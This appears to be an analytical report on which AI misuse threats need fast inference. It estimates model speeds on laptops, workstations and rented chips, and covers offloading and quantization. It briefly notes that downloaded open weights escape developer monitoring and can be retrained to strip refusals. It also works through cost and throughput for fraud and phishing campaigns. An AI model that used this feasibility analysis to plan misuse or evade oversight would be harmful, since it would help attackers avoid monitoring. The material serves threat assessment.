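# Which AI misuse and loss-of-control threats need fast inference, and which work on slow hardware

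## How to tell whether a threat needs fast inference

An open-weight AI model is one whose parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, are available for anyone to download, run and modify. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January. People can run open-weight models on their own machines, where no company sees the questions or answers. But the largest ones are far too big for an ordinary computer's memory, and a laptop that can run one at all may take half an hour to produce a page of text.

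How much protection this slowness gives against misuse depends on the use. A slow laptop can be adequate for a person who types in one hard question at night and reads the answer at breakfast. The same laptop can be useless for running a program that talks to people on the telephone, because the program has about a second to reply. Speakers usually leave gaps of only about 200 milliseconds between turns, according to *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends*. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* gives the example of a caller who asks a question, hears two seconds of silence and takes it for a no.

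### How a model writes an answer

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. The model handles text as tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, and responds to a request in two stages. In the first stage, called prefill, the model processes the prompt. The whole prompt is already available, so the machine can process many tokens in parallel. In the second stage, called decode, the model generates one token, adds it to the text so far, and runs again to produce the next.

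Every one of those runs has to fetch parameters from wherever the machine keeps them. That is why, as *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026) explains, calculating power usually limits the reading while the speed of memory often limits the writing. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) adds the two stages up, which in simplified form gives:

reply time = time to read the prompt + (tokens written × time per token)

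A machine that needs 10 milliseconds per token writes 100 tokens per second. Private machines are slower, and two measured speeds are useful reference points. "Laptop speed" is about 0.33 tokens per second, which the developer marcobambini measured for the 2.78-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 on a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory (*The WASTE inference engine*). "Workstation speed" is about 21.5 tokens per second, which *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports for an unreduced DeepSeek model on a two-processor machine with consumer graphics cards.

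The speed at which a model processes its prompt can matter as much as the speed at which it generates text. The workstation processes a 32,000-token prompt, about the length of a long report, within 30 seconds. The laptop is much slower. *WARP*, a later version of the laptop software, needs about 2.8 seconds for each position that an image occupies in the prompt, and the model processes those positions just as it does text. At that rate, a 32,000-token prompt would take about 25 hours to process before the model generated any text.

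### Latency, throughput and price

Latency is how long a reply takes to start and to finish. Throughput is the total number of tokens a machine processes per second across all its tasks. Operators routinely give up some of one to get more of the other. Fetching the model's parameters is the slow part of generating text, so a machine serving many people can fetch them once and use them to compute everyone's next token. Each person waits somewhat longer, but the machine processes far more tokens per second. *SiFAR* (2026) describes this tradeoff as standard in most inference software.

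Serving each user faster reduces the total number of tokens a chip can handle and raises the cost of each token. In SemiAnalysis' benchmarks, *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026), a B300 data-centre chip that gives each user 30 tokens per second handles 7,855 tokens per second in total, at $0.08 per million tokens. At 200 tokens per second per user, the total falls to 2,027 and the cost rises to $0.31 per million.

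Private machines gain much less from sharing. When Wang and colleagues ran two requests at once, total output rose from 21.5 to 33.6 tokens per second, while each request slowed to about 16.8. Running six at once raised the total to only 1.61 times the single-request rate. The gain is small because the model uses a design called mixture of experts, in which each token uses only a small part of the parameters. Different requests mostly need different parts, so a few requests running together can share little of the parameter fetching.

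Price is a separate consideration, because companies charge more for speed. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest widely available model, at $40 per million tokens written. A fast mode with up to 2.5 times the speed costs $80. Batch processing, for customers who can wait, costs $20, a quarter of the fast-mode price. According to Anthropic's *Batch processing* page, most batches finish in under an hour, with a limit of 24 hours. OpenAI also halves its price for requests that can take up to a day.

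### Who has to put up with slow hardware

Slow hardware constrains people who run open-weight or stolen models on their own machines, which they accept for the privacy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that a company offering a closed model through its own service can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its rules. None of that works on a copy in someone's home, and the developer can't take the copy back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that there is no central point from which to observe use after the download. The user can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges much easier with open weights than with closed models.

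Someone who uses a hosted service has plenty of speed but is limited by the bill and the chance that the company notices. Renting chips falls in between. The renter gets data-centre speed without the model developer looking on, but the rental company still has an account and a payment record, and it can cut the customer off. SemiAnalysis puts the rental price of a B300 at $2.26 to $3.00 an hour, and a model as large as Kimi K3 needs several of them at once.

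A finding that some threat "fails at laptop speed" therefore says less than it seems to. It means that a person can't carry out the threat on a laptop with that model. The same person might rent chips for an afternoon, and then money and the risk of exposure are the obstacles. (Over a longer horizon the balance may shift, since Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that heavier use of computing power at run time makes open and stolen weights less important.)

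### The four-part test

The test uses a few quantities. An attempt is one complete try at a task, such as writing one letter or one working program.

**The number of tokens per attempt, N,** varies widely. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software problems as agents, which took many steps and used tools without human help. These tasks used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code. Repeat runs of the same task could differ by a factor of 30, so any single value of N for agent work is a rough guess. Most of the tokens were input, because the agent feeds the whole history back to the model at every step. A private machine that stores the results of its earlier reading can skip most of that repetition, so the raw token count overstates the time it needs.

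**The longest tolerable reply time, L.** If *s* is the speed at which the machine writes for a single task, a threat is feasible only when

reading time + N/s ≤ L

When a person hears or reads the reply as the machine produces it, only the wait for the first words has to fit within L. After that, the machine only has to produce words as fast as the person listens or reads.

If a threat needs K attempts within a deadline D, the person's machines must together supply a throughput of at least K×N/D. Even a large K can require little throughput if N is small and D is long.

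K is often a guess, but when each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, a little probability gives it. The chance that all K attempts fail is (1 − p)^K. Someone who wants a probability *q* of at least one success therefore needs

K = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, a 95% chance of at least one success takes K = 299 attempts. This assumes the attempts are independent, but a model that misunderstands a problem will often misunderstand it the same way every time. K is then higher, and possibly infinite.

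**The expected gain exceeds the expected cost when p×V > C.** p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, V is what success is worth to the person, and C is the cost of an attempt, including electricity or fees, the person's time and the risk of punishment. This test is useful for fraud, where V is a sum of money. It is much less useful for someone who wants to kill people, because no sensible dollar figure exists for V, and about all one can conclude is that the price of computing won't deter them.

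Whether a threat needs fast inference depends mostly on whether it requires speed on one task or throughput across many. Ten laptops have ten times the throughput of one, but each still writes a reply at 0.33 tokens per second. Generating a single reply faster takes a faster machine or a smaller model.

Four outcomes follow.

| Outcome | When it applies | Do more slow machines help? |
|---|---|---|
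| Needs quick replies | One reply takes longer than L | No |
| Needs volume | Each attempt earns little, so the person needs a very large K | Yes, while p×V stays above C |
| Races a deadline | Someone else sets D, and V drops sharply once it passes | Only if the work splits into parallel parts |
| Patient | L and D are days or more, and K×N is modest | Hardly needed |

A threat can fit more than one row. For example, telephone fraud needs quick replies within each call and may also need a large number of calls. If both conditions apply, the stricter one determines whether the threat needs fast inference.

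### A 2,000-token answer

A 2,000-token answer to a short question is about 1,500 words long. A laptop generating 0.33 tokens per second takes about 101 minutes to write it, and a workstation takes 93 seconds. Both are fast enough for one person who wants one answer by morning, so this task does not need fast inference.

Suppose a customer-service desk wants that answer within 10 seconds. That requires 200 tokens per second on a single task. Neither machine is nearly that fast, and buying more of them wouldn't make up the difference.

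A shop that wants 1,000 such texts a day needs 1,000 × 2,000 / 86,400, or about 23 tokens per second, which is 71 laptops. A single workstation writing one text at a time falls just short. If it writes two at a time, it reaches 33.6 tokens per second and meets the target. Each text then takes two minutes instead of a minute and a half, but this doesn't matter because the shop only needs the daily total.

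K×N/D is only a lower bound on the throughput a person needs to meet a deadline. When steps depend on each other, the speed on a single task determines whether they finish in time. For example, an applicant with two hours left might want three drafts, each a revision of the one before. That is 6,000 tokens in 7,200 seconds, or 0.83 tokens per second, and three laptops together supply 0.99. The applicant still misses the deadline, because each draft must be finished before the next can start. One after another, the drafts take five hours at laptop speed and under five minutes at workstation speed, not counting any time the machine spends rereading text.

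If the laptop draws 50 watts and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the answer costs a little over one cent, so C is close to zero for somebody who already owns the machine. A $4,000 laptop bought for the purpose and run without pause for three years writes about 31 million tokens. That works out to roughly $128 per million tokens, about three times Fable 5.2's list price. Slow private hardware is therefore an expensive way to generate text in volume, and its appeal is privacy.

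### Smaller models run faster

All of this assumes that a person sticks with one model, which a real person wouldn't do. On the same MacBook Pro, marcobambini ran Kimi-Linear, a smaller model with 48 billion parameters, at about 8.9 tokens per second. That is 27 times as fast as the larger model, and it cuts the time for a 2,000-token answer from 101 minutes to under four. But the smaller model is worse at hard tasks. For any threat, then, we should ask whether a model good enough for the task is also fast enough on the hardware in question.

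Small models can sometimes match larger ones by doing more computation per question, which raises N (*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains*, 2026). The returns diminish, though. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, found that a reasoning mode using four times as many tokens raised Qwen3.5 27B's score on the firm's index by only five points.

When a person can simply try again after a failure, the average time per success is

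N / (s × p)

A model 27 times faster succeeds sooner on average as long as its *N/p* is less than 27 times as large. In an invented example, a big model succeeds half the time and uses 2,000 tokens per try, so at laptop speed it averages 3.4 hours per success. A small model that succeeds one time in ten and uses 8,000 tokens per try averages 2.5 hours, despite being much worse at the task. This works only where success is easy to tell from failure, as when a computer can run the output and check it. If checking takes expertise the person lacks, or a failed attempt alerts the victim, a low *p* is a far greater handicap than *N/p* reflects. If the small model can't do the task at all, *p* is zero and its speed doesn't help.

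Fast models keep improving. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to benchmarks. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, looked at more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year.

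Puri, a researcher at RAND, also simulated the computing load of disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns, scaled to historical cases, and concluded that consumer hardware could handle nearly all of them. The simulation is good evidence about speed but weaker evidence about quality, because it assumes models under 30 billion parameters, and Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that models of that size can carry out the campaigns. A threat therefore needs testing with at least two models: the largest that a private machine can run and the smallest that can do the job. For bulk text, these may differ greatly in size and speed. For the hardest technical work, the smallest adequate model may be the largest one available, in which case the person again has to wait 101 minutes for an answer.

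## How fast large models run on laptops and workstations

More than half of those 101 minutes go on reading the disk. Fetching parameters usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a memory or disk delivers, puts a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ bandwidth / bytes read per token

Bandwidth varies greatly, even within one computer. The main memory in the workstation Wang and colleagues used has a theoretical bandwidth of 1,228 GB per second. The MacBook Pro in the Kimi K3 tests gets about 273 GB per second from its memory and 12.78 from its internal disk. A disk in a USB enclosure reached only 0.94 GB per second.

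Mixture of experts reduces the number of bytes the machine reads per token. In a "dense" model, every token uses every parameter. Kimi K3 takes up 982 GiB on the laptop's disk, so if it were dense, reading its parameters would take more than 80 seconds per token. But K3 splits most of its parameters into small networks called experts, 896 in each of 92 layers, and a component called the router picks 16 of them per layer for each token. According to SGLang, a project that makes software for running models, each token uses 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion parameters, or 3.7%. The experts also work on a narrowed version of the data, which further reduces the weights the machine has to read, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026).

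In large mixture-of-experts models, the parameters that every token uses are a small share of the total. *Beyond Capacity* (Kim, Jin and Kim, 2026) surveyed models with 281 GB to 1.5 TB of weights and found that experts made up 94% to 99% of those weights. A machine can keep the rest in its fastest memory and put the experts in larger, slower memory or storage, which is called offloading. Without mixture of experts, offloading would be impractically slow for models this large.

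### Main memory or disk

People use the word "offloading" for two quite different arrangements.

One method moves experts from the graphics card's memory to the computer's main memory. A gaming card has 24 or 32 GB, so nearly all of a large model has to be stored elsewhere, and the main memory must be big enough to hold the whole model. When a token needs an expert that isn't on the card, the machine can copy the expert's weights to the card, or the CPU can do that expert's computation and send back only the result, which is far smaller than the weights.

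Sending weights to the graphics card slows the model down when it is writing. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain in *CCAMoE* that generating one token gives the card too little work to fill the transfer time, and the card can't start on later tokens because each depends on the one before. Transfers are less of a problem when the model is reading a prompt, because the card can use one transferred expert for many tokens.

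A mixture-of-experts model too large for a graphics card can run faster if the experts already on the card draft several tokens while the machine fetches the experts it will probably need. The full model then checks the whole draft in one pass, which preserves the full model's output. On an RTX 4090 gaming card with 24 GB of memory, a 30-billion-parameter model with 61 GB of weights generated 46 tokens per second this way, up to 2.33 times as fast as the best earlier systems.

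The other arrangement keeps experts on disk instead of in main memory, so the whole model doesn't have to fit in memory. K3 fits in a terabyte of disk space, which some laptops have, whereas a terabyte of main memory requires a server. But the MacBook's disk bandwidth is about 20 times lower than its own memory bandwidth and nearly 100 times lower than the workstation's memory bandwidth.

### Kimi K3 on a 64 GB laptop

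K3's published weights occupy 1.42 TB. The WASTE engine repacks them into 982 GiB by storing the experts in 3 bits per parameter instead of 4, which loses some accuracy. About 27 GB of always-used parameters stay in memory. For each token, the engine also uses 16 experts in each of 92 layers. That is 1,472 experts of about 12 MB each, or 17 GB in total.

Reading 17 GB at 12.78 GB per second takes 1.33 seconds, so the formula gives a ceiling of 0.75 tokens per second. The measured speed was 0.32 to 0.34 tokens per second, or about 3 seconds per token. According to a timing breakdown posted in a discussion on the K3 page of the model's developer, Moonshot AI, reading experts from disk took 53.5% of the generation time, about 1.6 seconds per token. Arithmetic on those experts took 20%, and most of the remainder went to the layers that relate each token to the earlier text.

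A faster disk would therefore give only a limited speedup. Even if disk reads took no time, the other work would still take 1.4 seconds per token, limiting the speed to about 0.7 tokens per second. Generation is much slower with the disk in the USB enclosure, where each token takes 13 seconds according to the developer and 18 seconds by the formula.

Other obvious improvements had limited or negative effects. Using the laptop's graphics processor made the engine 22% slower. marcobambini attributes this to the many small steps that must each wait for the previous one. Keeping more recently used experts in memory helped only up to a point. In tests of *WARP*, the engine's later version, increasing the memory for these experts from about 17 GB to 23 GB cut the speed from 0.63 tokens per second to less than 0.1, because the operating system ran short of memory and began moving data in and out.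 These results are a reason for caution about projections based on bandwidth alone. Before K3's release, marcobambini had used a smaller model to predict 1 to 1.5 tokens per second on this laptop, three to five times the speed it achieved.

Software has since made up some of the difference. By August 2026, *WARP* was generating 0.45 to 0.62 tokens per second on the same kind of laptop. It predicts which experts the next layer will need and starts reading them while the current layer is still computing. This cuts the time for a 2,000-token answer to between 54 and 74 minutes. Laptop speed, at 0.33 tokens per second, is therefore a low estimate, and a threat that needs less than twice that speed may now work on a laptop.

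Users can also make the model use fewer experts. With 8 experts per layer instead of 16, *WARP* reached 0.89 tokens per second, and the output matched the 16-expert output on the prompts tested. With 4 experts, it reached 1.06 tokens per second, but the model stopped following the prompt within a few tokens.

### Smaller models on laptops

K3 is an extreme case. In March 2026 the developer Dan Woods ran Qwen3.5-397B, a model about one-seventh the size of K3, from the disk of a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of memory. *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally* (Willison, 2026) describes how Woods had an AI coding agent run 90 experiments to find the fastest arrangement. With the experts stored at 2 bits per parameter, the model took up 120 GB. It wrote 5.5 tokens per second, using 4 experts per token instead of the usual 10.

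The coding agent judged the 2-bit output indistinguishable from the 4-bit output, though Willison found its description of the tests thin. Woods then found that the 2-bit version broke tool calling, the structured requests a model uses to operate other software. A model that can't call tools is of little use as an agent, so Woods switched to the 4-bit version, which handled them well. It takes up 209 GB and writes 4.36 tokens per second, which is modestly slower than the 2-bit version.

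Willison (2026) reported a week later that other hobbyists had used the technique to run Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, at about 1.7 tokens per second on a 128 GB MacBook, and the Qwen model at 0.6 tokens per second on an iPhone. The iPhone was faster than the laptop in the first K3 tests, but it was running a much smaller model.

Models run much faster when they fit entirely in memory. *DwarfStar*, a program written mainly for DeepSeek V4 Flash, runs a 2-bit version of that 284-billion-parameter model on a MacBook Pro M5 Max with 128 GB. It writes 39 tokens per second after a short prompt and 28 after a very long one. The short-prompt speed is above workstation speed and more than 100 times laptop speed. The tradeoff is a smaller and less precise model, since V4 Flash has a tenth of K3's parameters and the program stores most of them in about 2 bits each. Laptop speed, 0.33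 tokens per second, is for one of the largest open models on a mid-sized laptop, so it is a poor guide to how fast laptops run models in general.

*DwarfStar*'s tests also show the usual pattern, in which computing power limits how fast a model reads and memory speed limits how fast it writes. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine with the same 128 GB of memory as the MacBook, reads a short prompt slightly faster (826 tokens per second against 790) but writes less than half as fast (18 against 39).

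Linking two machines also affects reading and writing differently. Two MacBooks joined by a cable, each holding half of the model's layers, read long prompts up to 1.85 times as fast as one MacBook, because one can start on the next chunk of text while the other finishes the previous chunk. In a comparable test, writing became 19% slower because every token has to pass through both machines in turn. For writing, the main benefit of a second machine is the added memory, which allows larger models to run. Two Mac Studios with 512 GB each can hold a 4-bit version of the larger DeepSeek V4 PRO and write about 11 tokens per second.

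### A workstation with a terabyte of memory

Workstations get their speed by offloading model parameters to main memory. Wang and colleagues' machine has two AMD server processors, 1.15 TB of memory and two RTX 5090 gaming cards. It holds all 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-R1 in main memory at their original 8-bit precision. For each token, a graphics card does the attention step, which relates the token to the text so far, and then the processors run the chosen experts.

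In the paper's timings, attention takes about 350 microseconds in each of 61 layers, and the experts take about 450 microseconds in each of the 58 layers that have them. These steps run one after another, so they total 47 milliseconds per token, or 21 tokens per second, close to the measured 21.5. Kimi K2 ran at 22.4 tokens per second on the same machine despite having about a trillion parameters. Speed depends mostly on how many parameters the model uses for each token, while its total size determines how much memory the owner has to buy.

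Storing the experts at about 4 bits roughly halves the data that the processors must fetch, but it raised the speed only to 28 tokens per second because the attention step takes as long as before. KTransformers, the leading earlier program for this kind of machine, reached 22 tokens per second on the same hardware with a 4-bit model, which is about as fast as the newer system runs the uncompressed model.

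The gain in prompt-reading speed was larger. KTransformers runs the experts on the processors even while reading a prompt, and it peaked at around 500 tokens per second. Wang and colleagues instead stream all the experts through a graphics card, layer by layer, and process the whole prompt with each layer while it is loaded. This reads up to 1,200 tokens per second with one card and 1,800 with two. Sending 671 GB over a 64 GB-per-second link takes about 10 seconds however short the prompt is, so the system uses the processors to read prompts under 4,000 tokens.

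All of these tests assume that the machine is running nothing else, which is unrealistic for agents. A coding agent compiles and runs programs on the same processors that compute the experts. Zhong, Wang and Chen (2026), in *APTO*, replayed recordings of coding agents, whose tools raised processor use from 2% to 96% in under a second. On a PC with a 30-billion-parameter model, a heavy compiling job made KTransformers take 3.6 times as long per token and a more flexible program 2.6 times as long. If the workstation slowed as much, it would produce 6 to 8 tokens per second. Nobody has published that test for Wang and colleagues' system, and software can recover part of the loss. *APTO* shifts work to the graphics card when the processors are busy, and it ran coding agents about twice as fast as the older programs.

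### Why agents spend so long reading

A chat usually starts with a short question, so the user mostly waits for the model to write its answer. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading*, recorded an agent working on real software problems, where the model had to read much more than it wrote. The typical task began with 9,339 tokens of instructions, and in each later turn the agent wrote 155 tokens and got back 332 tokens of results from its tools.

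The K3 laptop reads at 0.47 tokens per second, barely faster than it writes. It processes the prompt in chunks, and neighboring tokens share some experts, so it loads less data from disk per token. But processing a chunk requires far more arithmetic at once, which a laptop does slowly. For the typical task, reading the opening instructions takes 5.5 hours. Each turn then takes about 8 minutes of writing and 12 minutes of reading the results. A 50-turn session lasts nearly 22 hours, with about 15 of them spent reading.

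That estimate assumes the machine stores the results of processing earlier text. If it had to reread the whole history at every turn, it would process about a million tokens, which would take 26 days. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on much faster machines, earlier programs often lost the stored results and had to reread long histories, and nearly all of those programs' sessions hit a 30-minute limit.

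The workstation reads the opening instructions in under 30 seconds and writes all 50 turns in six minutes. It is about 65 times as fast as the laptop for a one-question chat and about 2,500 times as fast for long prompts. Laptop hardware therefore hinders threats that involve an agent reading long documents or code much more than a comparison of writing speeds suggests.

### Many requests at once

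A short calculation shows how little a few requests gain from sharing a machine. Suppose each layer has E experts, each token uses k of them, and B requests each need one token. If the choices were random, the number of different experts that the machine has to read per layer would be

E × (1 − (1 − k/E)^B)

DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts per layer and uses 8 per token. Six requests processed together need about 44 experts, so the machine reads 5.5 times as much data as for one request to write six times as many tokens. Wang and colleagues' gain of 1.61 times at six requests comes mostly from splitting the requests into two groups, so that the graphics card can do attention for one group while the processors compute experts for the other.

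Together, 6,000 requests need all 256 experts. That takes only 32 times as much reading as a single request, and the reading is shared across 6,000 tokens.

In *BatchGen*, Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a system for this kind of work. It pauses each text partway through a layer until thousands of others have reached the same point, then loads each expert once and applies it to every text that needs it. Running the full DeepSeek-R1 on a machine with 1 TB of main memory and a single 24 GB graphics card, the system answered 8,500 math questions in 41.3 hours and 36,000 chat prompts in 328.5 hours. Based on the lengths of the texts, it wrote about 15 tokens per second in both cases, in addition to reading the prompts. The other programs they tried on this machine ran out of memory or would have needed more than 1,000 hours.

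The total is about 70% of workstation speed, from a machine with one modest graphics card. But a person waiting for any particular answer would find it unbearable. When 6,000 texts share 15 tokens per second, each one advances by a token every six or seven minutes, and a 500-token reply takes more than two days. Throughput is respectable while latency is worse than on the K3 laptop. The method also requires thousands of independent prompts that are ready at the start, so it suits a mailing list far better than a conversation or an agent whose next step depends on the last. (The K3 laptop can't do it yet, because its software handles one request at a time.)

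Zheng and colleagues studied the case of a small organization with a handful of simultaneous users. With eight simultaneous requests, DeepSeek V4 Flash generated 28.5 tokens per second on a machine with one L4, a low-power data-centre card, and 90.8 on a machine with eight L4s. The paper defines these speeds as per request, but the cards' memory bandwidth is too low for that, so they are almost certainly totals across all eight requests. Each request would then get about 4 tokens per second with one card and 11 with eight.

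With 16 concurrent requests, they found that offloading can help even when the model fits on the cards. Eight L4s can just hold all of V4 Flash, but that leaves only 5.5 GiB for the stored history of the conversations, enough for 124,000 tokens, or under 8,000 per user. Moving part of the model to main memory frees 49 GiB, enough for 1.1 million tokens, or nearly 70,000 per user. This can be faster for long histories, because the cards read the stored text for every new token but use most experts only occasionally. A group running agents for 16 people could not work with 8,000 tokens each, because the typical coding task starts with more than that.

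### Prices and daily output

Main memory used to be the cheap part of a large private machine. Wang and colleagues put the current standard type, DDR5, at about $3 per gigabyte, so their 1.15 TB would cost around $3,500. That price predates a severe shortage. Morales (2026), in *DDR5 laptop memory prices surge 6X in 12 months*, reports that prices had risen sixfold by September 2026 and that a laptop maker warned the shortage would last through 2027.

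Other indicators also rose, but by less. A basic laptop memory chip reached $27.50 in October, its nineteenth monthly record in a row and more than double the price a year earlier (Rojas, 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*). The three companies that make nearly all advanced memory now prioritise AI data centres over PCs. In the third quarter of 2026, industry revenue was up 369% on a year earlier, while shipments were up only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. These figures imply that the average price rose to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier, although some of that increase may reflect a shift towards more expensive types of memory.

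If the price of DDR5 has risen to between 4.5 and 6 times its earlier $3 per gigabyte, a gigabyte now costs roughly $13.50 to $18, and the workstation's memory alone costs between $15,600 and $20,700. The table below applies the same rate to every machine and excludes the cost of other parts. The estimates are rough for Apple's computers, because their memory is built in and Apple sets the price. The daily output figures assume that the model generates text nonstop and spends almost no time processing input.

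| Machine | Cost of memory, autumn 2026 (estimate) | Model | Tokens per second | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Pro M5 Pro, 64 GB | $900–1,200 | Kimi K3, 3-bit, from disk (laptop speed) | 0.33 | 28,500 |
| The same, with *WARP* | $900–1,200 | Kimi K3, 3-bit, from disk | 0.45–0.62 | 39,000–54,000 |
| MacBook M4 Max, 128 GB | $1,700–2,300 | Kimi K2.5, from disk | 1.7 | 147,000 |
| MacBook Pro M3 Max, 48 GB | $650–900 | Qwen3.5-397B, 4-bit, from disk | 4.36 | 377,000 |
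| Mac Studio M3 Ultra, 512 GB | $6,900–9,200 | DeepSeek V4 PRO, 2-bit, in memory | 9.6 | 826,000 |
| Server with one 24 GB card, 1 TB | $13,500–18,000 | DeepSeek-R1, thousands of texts at once | about 15 in total | 1.3 million |
| DGX Spark, 128 GB | $1,700–2,300 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 2-bit, in memory | 18 | 1.56 million |
| Two processors and two RTX 5090s, 1.15 TB | $15,600–20,700 | DeepSeek-R1, intact (workstation speed) | 21.5 | 1.86 million |
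| The same, six requests at once | $15,600–20,700 | DeepSeek-R1, intact | about 35 in total | 3 million |
| MacBook Pro M5 Max, 128 GB | $1,700–2,300 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 2-bit, in memory | 39 | 3.4 million |

A laptop produces 14 answers of 2,000 tokens each in a day, and a workstation produces about 930. It would take 65 K3 laptops to match one workstation.

If the workstation runs nonstop for three years, its memory alone adds $8 to $10 per million tokens, not counting the processors, graphics cards and electricity. SemiAnalysis measured costs well under a dollar per million tokens on data-centre chips. Expensive memory therefore strengthens the case for renting for anyone who wants to generate many tokens. Someone who insists on privacy can buy far less memory and stream the model from disk, though Morales reports that the flash chips in those disks are also in short supply. The shortage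 doesn't affect machines that people already own.

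## What quantization costs in quality and time

The workstation ran DeepSeek-R1 at its original precision, but most of the laptops ran quantized models, which store each parameter with fewer bits. Quantization saves memory and time but can make answers worse. A model that reasons before it answers may also reason for longer, which offsets some of the time saved.

### Rounding four weights

A 4-bit code can represent 16 different values, and a 2-bit code only four. Suppose the weights in one part of a model lie between −1 and 1, with the permitted values at equal distances across that range. Rounding four invented weights to the nearest permitted value gives this:

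| Original weight | At 4 bits | Size of error | At 2 bits | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.867 | 0.047 | 1.000 | 0.180 |
| −0.35 | −0.333 | 0.017 | −0.333 | 0.017 |
| 0.11 | 0.067 | 0.043 | 0.333 | 0.223 |
| −0.58 | −0.600 | 0.020 | −0.333 | 0.247 |

A common measure of quantization error is the root-mean-square error divided by the root-mean-square weight. This comes to 6% at 4 bits and 35% at 2 bits. At 2 bits, the weights −0.35 and −0.58 also become the same number.

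Practical methods do better than plain rounding. They give each small group of weights its own range, and most use sample text to see which errors affect the model's output. GPTQ, for example, compensates for rounding errors by adjusting the weights it hasn't yet rounded, while AWQ protects the weights that matter most to the output. The choice of sample text matters a lot. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds on a 3-bit model with 4 billion parameters, and switching from Wikipedia text to worked math solutions raised its average accuracy from 28% to 65%.

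### Large models lose less

Two models with the same number of bits per weight can therefore differ a great deal in quality. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, ran more than 800 evaluations on 76 quantized configurations, covering four methods, four bit widths and 11 benchmarks. They measured how much of a model's above-chance score survives:

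retention = (quantized score − chance score) / (original score − chance score)

At 4 bits, nearly all the models with 7 to 14 billion parameters kept over 90% of their unquantized performance. At 3 bits, Qwen3-8B kept 91% with the best method and 38% with plain rounding. Model size mattered about as much as the method. With GPTQ at 3 bits, retention rose from 31% for the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) to 88% for the largest one tested (14 billion). Zhou and colleagues also cite an earlier result for Llama 3.1, in which 3-bit GPTQ cut the average score from 73.7 to 59.2 for the 8-billion version but only from 79.0 to 77.0 for the 70-billion version.

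To explain the effect of size, they tracked how errors build up from layer to layer:

R(next layer) ≈ G × R + Q

R is the error entering a layer, relative to the signal. Q is the new error from rounding that layer's weights, and G is the factor by which the layer amplifies or shrinks the error it receives. Larger models generally had a smaller Q. In their middle layers, G was mostly near or slightly below 1, whereas the small models kept amplifying the error. Small differences in G compound over many layers. In an invented 30-layer model with Q = 0.01 throughout, the final error is 0.66 if G is 1.05 and 0.23 if G is 0.98.

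At 2 bits, larger models no longer had an advantage, and every Qwen3 model tested kept less than 9% of its above-chance score. But these tests only covered models up to 14 billion parameters, and other work has had better results at 2 bits.

### Short answers survive better than long reasoning

*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026) tests Qwen3-32B quantized from 16 bits to 2, with up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning per question. How much the quantization hurt performance depended heavily on the task.

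| Test | Score at 16 bits | Score at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 95.8% | 93.3% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 88.5% | 77.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 93.0% | 65.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.2% | 42.9% |
| AIME 2026 (harder competition math) | 70.0% | 16.7% |

The 8-billion-parameter version did much worse on the hard tests, and its MATH-500 score fell from 92% to 17%. But it still answered 85% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly, which is hard to reconcile with the near-total collapse that Zhou and colleagues found for 2-bit models of the same size. Differences in rounding or test conditions, such as how long the model could reason, presumably explain the discrepancy.

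Quantizing a model to 4 bits lowers its scores only slightly, even on reasoning. Lian and colleagues tested models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. None of the four 4-bit methods they tried lowered the 30-billion model's average reasoning score by as much as one point. At 3 bits, that model lost between 0.1 and 10.4 points, depending on the method. The 4-billion model lost 27 points on reasoning with 3-bit AWQ but only 3 on general questions. Each benchmark had at most 100 questions, so differences of a few points on any one of them may be chance.

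Quantized reasoning models make many of their errors by continuing to reason after they reach the right answer. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to classify a 1.5-billion-parameter model's errors on MATH-500, after checking its judgments against human labels. The 16-bit model reached the right answer and then abandoned it on 19 of the 500 questions, while a 3-bit AWQ version did so on 139, more than half of its errors.

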